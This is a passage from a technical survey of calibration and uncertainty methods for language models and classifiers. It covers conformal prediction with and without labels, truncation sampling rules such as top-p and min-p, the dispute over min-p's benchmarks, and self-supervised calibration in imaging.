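*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also attributes excessive questions to poor scores. In its method, the model first lists what the person might have meant, with a probability for each possibility, and then uses that list to judge the options, including "none". *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the problem that a robot can have the right plan and still fail the task. It sets the threshold for asking from complete runs of a task, each labeled by whether the robot succeeded, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure just as a wrong choice does.

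### Scores without labels and calibration without labels

All these methods compute a candidate's score without labels, but they need labels to choose which candidate's score goes in the calibration list, and therefore to set the threshold.

*TECP* (Xu, 2025) presents a method for open-ended questions in which this distinction is easy to miss. The program samples ten answers to each question and scores each answer by summing the entropy of its tokens. Xu correctly calls this measure "reference-free", since it requires no reference answer, and also describes the method as working without labelled supervision.

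The calibration nevertheless uses reference answers twice, and someone must supply them beforehand. The program first discards every question for which none of the ten samples is close enough in meaning to the reference answer. It then builds the calibration list from the entropy scores of the correct samples.

The first step also limits the guarantee to questions for which the model samples at least one correct answer, because Xu applies the same filter to the test questions. Suppose a model does this for 70% of questions, and the sets contain a correct answer for 95% of those. Coverage over all questions is then 66.5%. No threshold could help with the other 30%, because none of their samples are correct.

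Xu tested six open models on questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. At an error level of 0.1, coverage on the retained questions was between 94% and 100% for most models, but the prediction sets contained about nine of the ten samples. They contained about five at an error level of 0.5 and about one at 0.9, with almost no difference between models, and random scores would give the same set sizes.

Another possible explanation is a variant Xu mentions, which puts the scores of all samples in the calibration list, whether they are right or wrong. At an error level of 0.1, this would give sets of about nine samples however good the score was. Without the filter, the variant would need no labels, but its 90% would then be how often the set keeps one of the model's own samples, with no guarantee that any of them is correct.

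## How are thresholds chosen when no right next token exists?

Developers mostly choose thresholds by hand, trying a few values and judging the resulting text. Conformal prediction can't set the threshold, because free generation has no true labels. Several next tokens may be acceptable, and whichever the program picks becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

The program still needs a rule for which tokens to allow. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that always choosing the most probable continuation leads to text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Drawing at random from the whole vocabulary sometimes picks an unsuitable token, because the model spreads a little probability over thousands of them, the "unreliable tail". If these tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 200 tokens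 is 87%, and the model then has to continue the text from it.

Truncation sampling removes the tail of the next-token distribution, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one, and draws the next token from those.

### Four rules for cutting the list

Suppose the model gives seven tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. With running totals of 0.70, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.91, p = 0.9 keeps four tokens.

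Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule and recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. The top token here has probability 0.70, so a fraction of 0.1 sets the cut-off at 0.07 and keeps two tokens.

An entropy-based rule lowers the cut-off when the model's probabilities are spread thinly. η-sampling, from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), keeps the tokens whose probability is above

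η = min(ε, α × exp(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and ε is a small number such as 0.0009. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, list the rule with α equal to the square root of ε, which is 0.03. The entropy in the example is 1.11, so the second term is about 0.01, the cut-off is 0.0009 and all seven tokens stay. The entropy term matters for flatter distributions. If 2,000 tokens had a probability of 0.0005 each, a fixed cut-off of 0.0009 would remove them all, while the entropy term lowers the cut-off to 0.000015 and keeps them.

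The last column of the table applies the same settings to a flat distribution, in which ten tokens have a probability of 0.10 each.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Model's probability kept | Tokens kept if ten have 0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 0.91 | 9 |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 2 | 0.80 | 10 |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 7 | 1.00 | 10 |

All four rules keep the top of the ranked list and differ only in where they stop, so for any two of them, one set contains the other. Khanbayov and Kurban found that most truncation rules in use have this form. Locally typical sampling is an exception because it favours tokens that are about as surprising as the average token, as measured by the entropy. At one setting, it left out the most probable token in 8.8% of the steps they logged.

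Top-k, top-p and min-p each amount to a nonconformity score with a cut-off. For top-k, the score is the token's rank. For top-p, it is the total probability of the tokens ranked higher. For min-p, it is the top token's probability divided by the token's own. All three rules lack the conformal step that derives the cut-off from true labels.

### Calibrating on the model's own tokens

A developer could draw the missing label from the model. For each of 1,000 contexts, the program samples one token from the model's full probability distribution, treats it as the true next token, and computes its cumulative-probability score with the random term. It then takes the 901st smallest score as the threshold for a 90% target. The result can be predicted without running the program.

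1. Line up the tokens by rank between 0 and 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. In the example, the first token has the segment from 0 to 0.70, the second from 0.70 to 0.80, the third from 0.80 to 0.86 and the fourth from 0.86 to 0.91.
2. The score of a token is a random point in its segment, because the random term moves it down from the segment's upper end by a random part of the segment's length.
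3. The program draws each token with a probability equal to the length of its segment.
4. The score is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so P(s ≤ t) = t for every t in that range.

This holds in the example for t = 0.9. The first three tokens always score below 0.9, and the program draws one of them with probability 0.86. It draws the fourth with probability 0.05, and that token scores below 0.9 in four cases out of five, which adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and brings the total to 0.90.

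The threshold is the 901st smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.90, the level the developer chose, and a standard deviation of about 0.01. None of the four steps requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, so a model trained on scrambled text would get the same threshold as the best model available.

The guarantee is valid for the model's own draws, even though the tokens in a generated text depend on one another. Each score is uniform whatever text came before it, so the scores are independent. However, the developer must draw from the full list. If the program discards every draw that scores above 0.9 and draws again, the scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and a second calibration returns a threshold of about 0.81.

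With other scores, the threshold isn't known beforehand, but its meaning is the same. The chance that a set contains a token drawn from the model equals the total probability the model gives to the tokens in that set. Khanbayov and Kurban average this probability over 200 maths problems to compare rules at equal strength, which doesn't require knowing a right token.

Writers' choices can differ from the model's probabilities. Suppose writers at this point in a text would choose the first token 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. The top-p set of four tokens holds 91% of the model's probability but contains the writer's token only 70% of the time. Calibrating on the model's own draws would leave the threshold at 0.90, while calibrating on tokens that writers chose would raise it to 0.98, where the set includes six tokens and covers 90% of their choices.

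A top-p set therefore holds at least 90% of the model's probability by construction, but a user can rely on it to cover 90% of real outcomes only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and OPT's were slightly off.

Another option is to calibrate the threshold on text people wrote, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with Wikipedia before using the thresholds to generate text. The guarantee then holds only if contexts the model wrote are exchangeable with contexts people wrote. This is doubtful, because one odd token can lead the model into text unlike anything in the calibration set.

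### Why removing unlikely tokens can help

Truncation may improve text even if its coverage is unknown. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if the model's error is limited, a high enough cut-off removes every token that could not occur.

Write p*(y) for the true probability of token y in the current context and p̂(y) for the model's. The assumption is that the model never understates the logarithm of a true probability by more than some number δ. This means that

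p̂(y) ≥ e^(−δ) × p*(y) for every token y.

If a token has zero true probability, the true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to one, so the model gives those tokens at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the impossible token. A rule that keeps only tokens whose model probability is above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore never keeps an impossible token.

If the model always gives each token at least 95% of its true probability, impossible tokens have a total probability of at most 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.05 removes them all. In the seven-token example, this cut-off leaves three tokens. The cut-off may also remove good tokens, since one that writers use 4% of the time could easily fall below it. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

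The cut-off needed for the guarantee depends on the size of δ. If the model can understate a token's probability by half, the cut-off has to be 0.5, which leaves at most one token and often none. With a cut-off of 0.0009, the guarantee holds only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability, which is hard to believe of any model.

Finlayson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error from the lowest probability the model assigns to any token. This limit needs no further assumptions, but it is too loose to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the lowest probability is at most 1/50,000, so the cut-off would have to be at least 0.99998. A useful δ therefore has to be assumed, and checking it would require the true probabilities.

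Low cut-offs can still work in practice because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability lands on one impossible token. If a misplaced probability of 0.05 is spread evenly over 5,000 impossible tokens, each gets 0.00001, and even a cut-off of 0.0009 removes them. This explanation relies on a second assumption, that the model spreads its misplaced probability over many tokens.

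The "true" probabilities are also hard to define for natural language. Finlayson and colleagues concede this and use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. A token then has a positive true probability if somebody might write it, so "Sydney" has one after "The capital of Australia is", even though it is wrong. According to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, the ideal cut-off depends on the entropy of the true distribution. That entropy is unavailable, so the entropy-based rule, η-sampling, uses the model's entropy instead.

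A cut-off can't remove a bad token that the model ranks above a good one without also removing the good one. Finlayson and colleagues address this by using a known limitation of language models. A model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution, and some of its errors follow a predictable pattern. Their method keeps a token only if every distribution consistent with the model's output, under their assumptions, gives that token a positive probability. In a toy case with three tokens, it rejects the one with probability 0.33 and keeps the ones with probabilities 0.50 and 0.17. The gains on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, were modest. Human raters preferred the new method in 43% of pairs and η-sampling in 38% in one comparison, and the split was 48% to 47% in another.

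### How researchers judge the rules

Since no single token is right, researchers judge whole texts. They measure how closely the texts resemble human writing, ask people or another language model to rate quality and diversity, or give the model problems whose final answers they can check. The best setting can depend on the measure. Finlayson and colleagues' raters preferred the more restrictive of two settings, but each rater saw only one text per method and so couldn't judge diversity.

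The longest dispute concerns min-p. Its proposed advantage is at high temperatures, which make text more varied by flattening the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that the model must continue after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The probability of "light" is 98.3% at a temperature of 1 but 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, top-p at 0.9 admits many poor tokens to reach 90%, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

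Their benchmark results with Mistral 7B, an open model, fit this account. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, top-p solved 27.7% and min-p 30.9% at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, top-p solved 0.7% and min-p 18.4%. But both rules did better at 0.7, where top-p solved 36.1% and min-p 35.2%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p 0.5% at a temperature of 3. Each question has four options, so min-p did about as well as guessing would.

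In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't show min-p to be better. Their most serious objections were to the human study. Participants had rated three methods, but the original paper left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. It also pooled all the settings into one test. Some of those settings had top-p at 0.1, which keeps only one token whenever the most likely one has a probability of at least 10%, so the three stories that participants compared were bound to be alike. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to produce diverse text. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

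They also repeated the maths benchmark with nine model families and sizes, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips. They compared each method's best score from the same number of settings, and min-p scored about the same as the others. After min-p's developers objected to the prompt format, min-p scored higher in a second run for two of the models.

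Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores and withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also ran a second human study that applied the temperature before truncation. In the first study, the software had applied it afterward, which weakens the effect of any truncation rule. The table gives the average ratings for quality and diversity, on a scale from 1 to 10.

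| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p keeps text readable at some settings where top-p fails completely. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody needs these settings, because a lower temperature gives better text with either rule. At a temperature of 1, min-p scored 7.57 for quality and top-p scored 6.67, but sampling without truncation scored 7.43.

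This argument depends on the diversity score of 7.80. If it is right, min-p at a temperature of 2 produced the most diverse stories in the study, though with some loss of quality, and a writer might accept that. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published data that the score should be 5.80, which would mean the higher temperature brought no gain in diversity. The revised paper still gives 7.80.

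Ratings by a language model are also inconclusive. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, min-p at a temperature of 1.5 won 56.5% of comparisons against plain sampling at a temperature of 1, the best result among about 40 configurations. Repeating the test with a different random seed gave a win rate of 52.9%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

The critique is also limited, because its large experiment covered only maths problems, while min-p is mainly meant for creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues say new evidence might lead to different conclusions. The evidence so far supports min-p as a safeguard at high temperatures and shows no reliable gain at ordinary ones.

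### Newer rules

Several newer rules also compute their cut-off from the model's output alone. Khanbayov and Kurban's list includes top-nσ, Top-H and min-k. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw scores are within n standard deviations of the highest, Top-H limits the entropy of the kept tokens, and min-k sets its cut-off at a steep drop in the ranked raw scores. P-less sampling has no setting to tune. Its cut-off is the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token. In the seven-token example this is 0.51, so only the first token stays.

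In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) objects to p-less sampling for the same reason as to min-p, that its main results compare it with rivals at default settings. In the p-less paper's wider search over settings on GSM8K with Llama-2-7b, top-p at 0.4 scored 0.264 on a summary of accuracy across temperatures, and p-less scored 0.267. Schaeffer is a party to the dispute, and conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique of min-p. Schaeffer accepts that a rule would still be useful if it nearly matched the best tuned alternative without any tuning.

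A model can solve about the same number of problems under two sampling rules even when the rules produce different texts. In the seven-token example, the min-p set holds 0.80 of the model's probability and the top-p set holds 0.91. A program can run both rules together by drawing one token from the top-p set for both, then redrawing for min-p only if that token is outside the min-p set. Both rules then pick the same token with probability 0.80/0.91, or 88%. After ten such steps, the two texts have diverged in 72% of cases.

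Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 in this way on GSM8K, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The texts diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of cases and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%. Yet across eight pairs of rules, accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

Differences this small are hard to measure. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a gap of one percentage point between the same two rules, even with this paired method, would take eight answers to every GSM8K problem and about 210 to every problem on AIME 2025, a competition paper with only 30 problems. By a more cautious estimate of how much problems vary, no number of answers would be enough for AIME. They add that all their tasks have short, checkable answers, while developers designed most of these rules for open-ended writing, where the differences could be larger.

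## Can coverage of the truth be guaranteed without labels?

A method that sees only unlabelled inputs can't guarantee coverage of the truth for all data unless its prediction sets are nearly as large as the full list of labels. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* for a more general setting, where each calibration example comes with a set of labels that includes the true one. For example, a photograph tagged "squirrel" comes with the set {fox squirrel, grey squirrel}. An unlabelled photograph is the case where the set contains every label, and so gives no information about which one is true.

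### The impossibility result

Suppose a procedure takes a trained classifier, 1,000 unlabelled photographs and one new photograph, and returns a set of labels for the new photograph. Suppose also that this set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, no matter how the true labels depend on the photographs.

1. Pick any label, such as beaver, and imagine a world with the same photographs in which the true label is always beaver. The guarantee holds there too, so the set contains "beaver" with probability at least 90%.
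2. The procedure never sees a label, so it returns the same sets with the same probabilities in the imagined world and in the real one.
3. In the real world, the set therefore also contains "beaver" with probability at least 90%, and the same argument works for every other label.

The average size of a set is the sum, over all labels, of the probability that the set contains the label. With K possible labels,

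E|C(X)| = Σ P(y ∈ C(X)) ≥ K(1 − α).

With α = 0.1, this is 3.6 labels for the four animals and 45,000 tokens for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

A good classifier doesn't help, because the guarantee must also hold in worlds where the classifier is wrong. In one such world, each photograph's true label is the one the procedure is least likely to include, and the set must still contain it 90% of the time on average.

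The earlier result about single inputs led to the same set sizes, but it required coverage at each input. Here the user asks only for average coverage, which ordinary conformal prediction provides with small sets. Labelled calibration examples avoid the problem at step 2. In a world of beavers, all the calibration labels would be "beaver", so the scores and the threshold would change. Tokens sampled from the model would not change, so the 90% guarantee from calibrating on them can't refer to the truth.

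The proof relies on the requirement that coverage hold in every possible world. A user who makes assumptions about the world can rule out some of those possibilities. For instance, if the user assumes that the classifier is right 95% of the time, a prediction set containing only its top answer has 95% coverage without any calibration. An assumption can therefore replace the labels, but coverage is no longer guaranteed if the assumption is wrong.

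### Self-labels and a known accuracy

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, replace each missing calibration label with the model's top answer and run split conformal prediction with target coverage 1 − α. Assuming the model's accuracy is 1 − β, the coverage of the true label is at least 1 − α − β.

A short proof looks only at the new input.

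1. The top answers' scores for the n calibration inputs and the new input all come from the same calculation, so the rank proof applies to them. The set therefore leaves out the model's top answer with probability at most α.
2. The top answer is wrong with probability at most β.
3. If neither of these things happens, the set contains the true label. The probability that at least one of them happens is at most α + β.

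Step 1 holds for any model, but it only guarantees coverage of the model's own top answer. Any guarantee about the true answer depends on the accuracy assumed in step 2.

Flechsig and Pilz give another proof of the theorem, but it has a gap. One of their lemmas states that the threshold from self-labels is at least as high as the threshold from true labels with probability at least 1 − β. To prove it, they search the calibration scores for a suitable example, then treat that example as if it had been picked in advance. But an example chosen for its scores can be much more likely than the others to have a wrong self-label.

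A simple case shows that the lemma is false. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and always gives its top answer a probability above one half, and the score is one minus the probability. Every self-label then scores below 0.5, but the true label scores above 0.5 whenever the top answer is wrong. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, two wrong answers are enough to put the true-label threshold above 0.5. At least two of the 19 answers are wrong 58% of the time, so the self-label threshold is too low at least 58% of the time, while the lemma's limit is 10%. The theorem still holds because the short proof doesn't need the lemma.

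### The body-weight example

Flechsig and Pilz tested their method on the heights and weights of 10,000 people. The task was to sort people into four classes by sex and by whether they were overweight, with the dividing line at a body mass index of 25. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 6,000 people. They used 1,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing, with a 95% target.

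| | True labels | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability a label needs to enter the set | 0.174 | 0.575 |
| Coverage on the test data | 95.1% | 86.8% |
| Guaranteed coverage | 95% | 83.7% |

The classifier's accuracy on the calibration data was 88.7%, so β is 11.3% and the guarantee for self-labels is 95% − 11.3% = 83.7%. The result meets this guarantee but is well below the 95% target.

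One woman in the test data was 154 cm tall and weighed 59 kg, which gives a body mass index of 24.9, just inside the normal range. The classifier gave 0.625 to "overweight woman" and 0.264 to "woman of normal weight". The prediction set contained both classes when the threshold was calibrated with true labels, but only the wrong class when it was calibrated with self-labels. Self-labels counted the classifier's mistakes on similar borderline cases as correct, so the threshold did not account for them.

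Always giving the top answer has coverage equal to the accuracy, 1 − β, which is higher than this method's guarantee of 1 − α − β for any α above zero. In this example, the top answer alone would be right about 88.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the self-labelled sets. The cut-off of 0.575 is above one half, so each set contains either the top answer or nothing. The sets have lower coverage because calibration removed some top answers that were right.

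The empty sets could still serve as a warning. If about 5% of the sets are empty, as the 95% target implies, the top answer is right for about 91% of the remaining people. If the classifier is often unsure, self-labelled sets can also hold several labels, and their coverage may then exceed the classifier's accuracy. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because its bound is the same however large the sets are.

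For numerical answers, the unlabelled data make no difference. Suppose we know that a house-price model is within £20,000 of the true price at least half the time. The method gives each calibration house a made-up price exactly £20,000 from the model's prediction. Every score is then £20,000, so the threshold is £20,000 for any α that the calibration set is large enough to support. The interval is therefore the prediction plus or minus £20,000, which we already assumed has at least 50% coverage, while the theorem guarantees only 50% − α.

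The guarantee also requires knowing the accuracy, which Flechsig and Pilz estimated from the true labels of the calibration data. They acknowledge that this adds uncertainty to the guarantee. They have in mind a case where data protection rules let a developer share a trained model but no labelled data. But a developer who can measure the accuracy could use the same labels to compute q̂ and share that instead.

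### Self-labels when the data change

Self-labels seem more attractive when the only labelled data are old and the inputs have changed. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study this case in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They assume that the class proportions stay the same, the inputs within each class move only a limited distance, and the classifier's scores change smoothly as the inputs move. Their guarantee replaces β with the classifier's loss on the old data plus a term for how far the inputs have moved. The loss counts a wrong answer in full, and a right answer in part if the classifier only narrowly preferred it.

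Their nonconformity score for a label is the highest raw score among the other labels minus the label's own. Apart from ties, the top answer therefore has a negative score and every other label has a positive one. If the top answers are used as self-labels, the threshold is also negative, so each prediction set contains either the top answer or nothing, and coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

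As a partial remedy, the researchers propose keeping the self-label where the classifier is confident and using a random label where it is unsure. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The researchers use labelled examples from the old data to decide how unsure the classifier must be for a random label to replace the self-label.

They added noise to images and changed their appearance, then tested these methods on them with an 80% coverage target. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives coverage and average set size.

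| Test images | Old labels | Self-labels | Some random labels | New true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong noise | 37% / 0.45 | 51% / 0.80 | 76% / 2.65 | 80% / 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 30% / 0.83 | 29% / 0.79 | 78% / 4.84 | 80% / 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, mild noise | 75% / 4.52 | 42% / 0.80 | 93% / 15.23 | 80% / 5.76 |

Self-labels helped on MNIST, made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and did much worse than the old labels on CIFAR-100. With self-labels, the average set size was about 0.8 in every row, because the method includes the top answer 80% of the time, however often that answer is wrong. A user who looked only at the set sizes would not know that coverage had fallen to 29%.

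The random labels improved coverage in all three rows, and Siahkali and colleagues prove that adding them can never lower coverage below that of plain self-labels. But the random labels can raise the threshold too much, as on CIFAR-100, where the sets held 15 labels although six were enough. They can also raise it too little, as on MNIST with even stronger noise, where coverage was only 53%. Coverage reaches the target only if the random labels add at least as much coverage as the wrong self-labels remove, and tuning on old data doesn't ensure this.

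### Label weights from the training data

A classifier is usually trained on labelled data. The training examples can't serve as the calibration set, because the classifier was fitted to them, but their labels can still help with calibration. Mazuelas (2025), in *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*, uses the training labels to estimate which labels the unlabelled calibration inputs are likely to have.

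Each calibration input Xᵢ receives a weight wᵢ(y) for every possible label y. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one for each input. True labels would give weight one to the right answer and zero to the rest. Self-labels would give weight one to the top answer. Mazuelas chooses the weights so that the weighted calibration data look as much as possible like the m labelled training examples (X̃ⱼ, Ỹⱼ):

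minimise over w: max over f in F of | (1/n) Σᵢ Σᵧ wᵢ(y) f(Xᵢ, y) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ, Ỹⱼ) |.

Each f in the family F is a test function that assigns a number to a labeled input. The formula gives the weights that minimize the largest difference between any test function's averages on the two data sets. Statisticians use this largest difference to test whether two samples come from the same source, so successful weights make the calibration data statistically indistinguishable from the training data.

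Suppose 30% of the training photographs were taken at night and 40% of those show marmots. A test function could equal 1 for a night photograph labeled "marmot" and 0 otherwise. Its average over the training data is 0.12, so the weights for "marmot" on the night photographs in the calibration set should add up to about 12% of the total weight. If the classifier mistakes every marmot at night for a squirrel, self-labels would give "marmot" no weight on those photographs, and the threshold would not reflect the mistake.

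The program then scores every label of every calibration input. It sorts the scores, gives each the weight wᵢ(y)/n, and sets q̂ to the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches (1 − α)(1 + 1/n). The user can add other knowledge as a constraint. For instance, if the user knows that the classifier's error rate is at most 10%, the program can limit the total weight on labels other than the top answers to 10%.

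The method is compatible with the impossibility result because it uses labels, but it needs a stronger assumption than ordinary conformal prediction, which allows training data from any source. This method's training data must come from the same source as the calibration data and new inputs. For example, weights learned from studio photographs could be wrong for photographs taken at a zoo.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the coverage is at least

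1 − α − G − √(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

where G = V + D + 2(Rₙ + Rₘ) + B√((1/n + 1/m) log(2/δ) / 2). The last term of the coverage formula also appears when the calibration labels are known. G is the extra cost of not having them.

- V is an upper limit on the difference between the two data sets that remains after the optimisation.
- D measures how well a function in F can imitate the prediction set, meaning the function that is 1 for labels in the set and 0 for the others.
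- Rₙ and Rₘ are the Rademacher complexities of F, which measure how well its functions can fit random noise in n or m examples.
- B is the largest amount by which the values of any one function in F can differ. Its term allows for chance differences between the samples.

A richer family F approximates the prediction set better, which lowers D, but it also fits noise better, which raises the Rademacher terms. The bound is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With n = m = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and B = 1, the two square-root terms alone are 3.9 and 5.5 percentage points, so for a 90% target the guaranteed coverage is at most 81%.

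The experimental results were much better than this. Mazuelas ran experiments on nine data sets, with 1,000 calibration inputs, a 90% coverage target and 400 random splits of each. On CIFAR-10, average coverage was 91% with label weights, 90% with true labels and 88% with self-labels. The prediction sets contained about one label on average with either the weights or the true labels. CIFAR-10 was an easy test because the classifier's error rate was only 4%, so its top answer alone would have been correct about 96% of the time.

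On a harder data set of forest types, coverage was 89% with label weights and 90% with true labels, but only 62% with self-labels. Label weights worked less well on a 26-class data set of letters, where coverage was 85%. The bound also gets worse as the number of classes grows, because D adds up the errors over all labels and the test functions must describe more combinations of inputs and labels.

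This limitation rules out applying the method directly to next tokens. With 1,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 50,000, the program would have 50 million weights to solve for. The assumption about the source would also be doubtful for contexts that the model generated itself.

Users who can refit the model could instead use full conformal prediction or cross-validation, which need no separate calibration set. Label weights are more useful when refitting the model would take too much compute. Computing the weights takes tens to hundreds of seconds for up to ten classes and 3,000 calibration inputs.

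### A known noise model in imaging

In some scientific fields, knowledge of the measuring instrument can replace the labels. A scanner or telescope records a blurred, noisy version of an image, and a program estimates the original. The label is the true image, which is often impossible to obtain. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (Everink, Tamo Amougou and Pereyra, 2025) calibrates prediction sets for such programs from the noisy measurements alone.

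Write x for the measurement, which is the input, and y for the true image. The assumption is

x = Ay + ε,

where A is a known description of what the instrument does to an image, such as blurring, and ε is normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation σ. If f(x) is the restored image and m the number of measured values, the nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = ‖Ay − Af(x)‖² / m.

This is the mean squared difference between what the instrument would record from each of the two images without noise. It depends on the unknown true image, but Stein's unbiased risk estimate, known as SURE, estimates it without y:

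SURE(x) = ‖x − Af(x)‖² / m − σ² + (2σ²/m) div(Af(x)).

The divergence, div, adds up how much each value of Af(x) changes when the corresponding measured value changes slightly.

The formula is easiest to derive when there is no blur, so that x = y + ε. The difference between the measurement and the restored image then satisfies

‖x − f(x)‖² = ‖y − f(x)‖² + ‖ε‖² + 2ε·y − 2ε·f(x).

The left side is known, and the first term on the right is the unknown squared error. ‖ε‖² averages mσ², and ε·y averages zero because the noise doesn't depend on the true image. The restored image f(x) does depend on the noise, but Stein showed that when the noise is normally distributed, ε·f(x) averages σ² times the divergence of f. Rearranging and dividing by m gives SURE.

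SURE can be checked on a program that returns the noisy image unchanged. The program's average error is σ², since all the noise is still in the image. The difference between measurement and output is zero, which on its own could make the program look perfect, but SURE also includes the divergence. The divergence is m because every output value moves exactly with its measured value, so SURE gives 0 − σ² + 2σ² = σ², the correct error.

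Calibration replaces the unknown scores with their SURE estimates and computes the threshold as usual. The set for a new measurement contains every image close enough to the restored one to fall within that threshold. The coverage guarantee becomes approximate because SURE is correct on average but not for each image, and its random errors spread the scores out slightly. These errors are usually small for large images, where the estimate averages over many thousands of values.

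Everink and colleagues tested noise removal and deblurring with 900 noisy images for calibration and 200 test images whose originals they had. Coverage was close to the target at every level and close to what calibration with true images achieved. In the noise-removal test, they also trained the restoration program on the same 900 images. This breaks the rule that the score must be fixed before calibration, but it did no visible harm.

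The results depend on knowing the noise level. Suppose σ is 0.1, the true score is 0.002 and the divergence is 0.1m. The mean squared difference between the measurement and the restored image is then about 0.010. If a user believes σ is 0.11, SURE gives 0.010 − 0.0121 + 0.0024, or about 0.0003. A 10% error in the noise level therefore makes the estimated score about a sixth of its true value, and the prediction sets shrink accordingly.

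Tamo Amougou, Pereyra and Pascal (2025) point out in *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* that a normal distribution is a poor description of the noise in many sensors. In sensors that count particles of light, for example, the noise grows with the brightness of the image. The researchers replace SURE with a version for this kind of noise and again get coverage close to that of calibration with true images.

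*Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to maps of dark matter. Astronomers infer these maps from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies, and nobody can observe the true map. Simulated maps could supply labels, but they depend on a cosmological model, which could bias astronomers' conclusions. The researchers flip, rotate and shift each restored map, simulate new measurements from it and restore those to see how much the result varies. They then use SURE to choose a single multiplier for the size of all the prediction sets. With 1,000 simulated observations for calibration and 1,000 for testing, coverage stayed close to the target.

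Aldridge and colleagues describe two limits. First, SURE can't detect errors in anything the instrument doesn't record. If an instrument records only the sum of two pixels, a restored image with values 0 and 8 looks perfect even when the true values are 3 and 5. Dark-matter mapping loses only the average level of the map, but other instruments lose much more. Second, calibration needs many exchangeable observations, while astronomers prefer to work with one complete map of the sky.

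In all these experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves, so their noise model was correct by construction. The tests show that the method works when the noise model is correct, but they can't show that the noise model is correct for a real instrument.

This approach has no obvious counterpart for language models. Engineers can separately study the physical process that turns a true image into a measurement, but a language model's answers come from its training, and nobody has a formula for how they scatter around the truth. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, its outputs contain no noise from which to estimate the error.

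### A calibrated second model

Another model can also supply the missing information, although the existing method adjusts probabilities instead of building prediction sets. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong model whose probabilities are inaccurate and a weaker reference model whose probabilities it assumes are calibrated.

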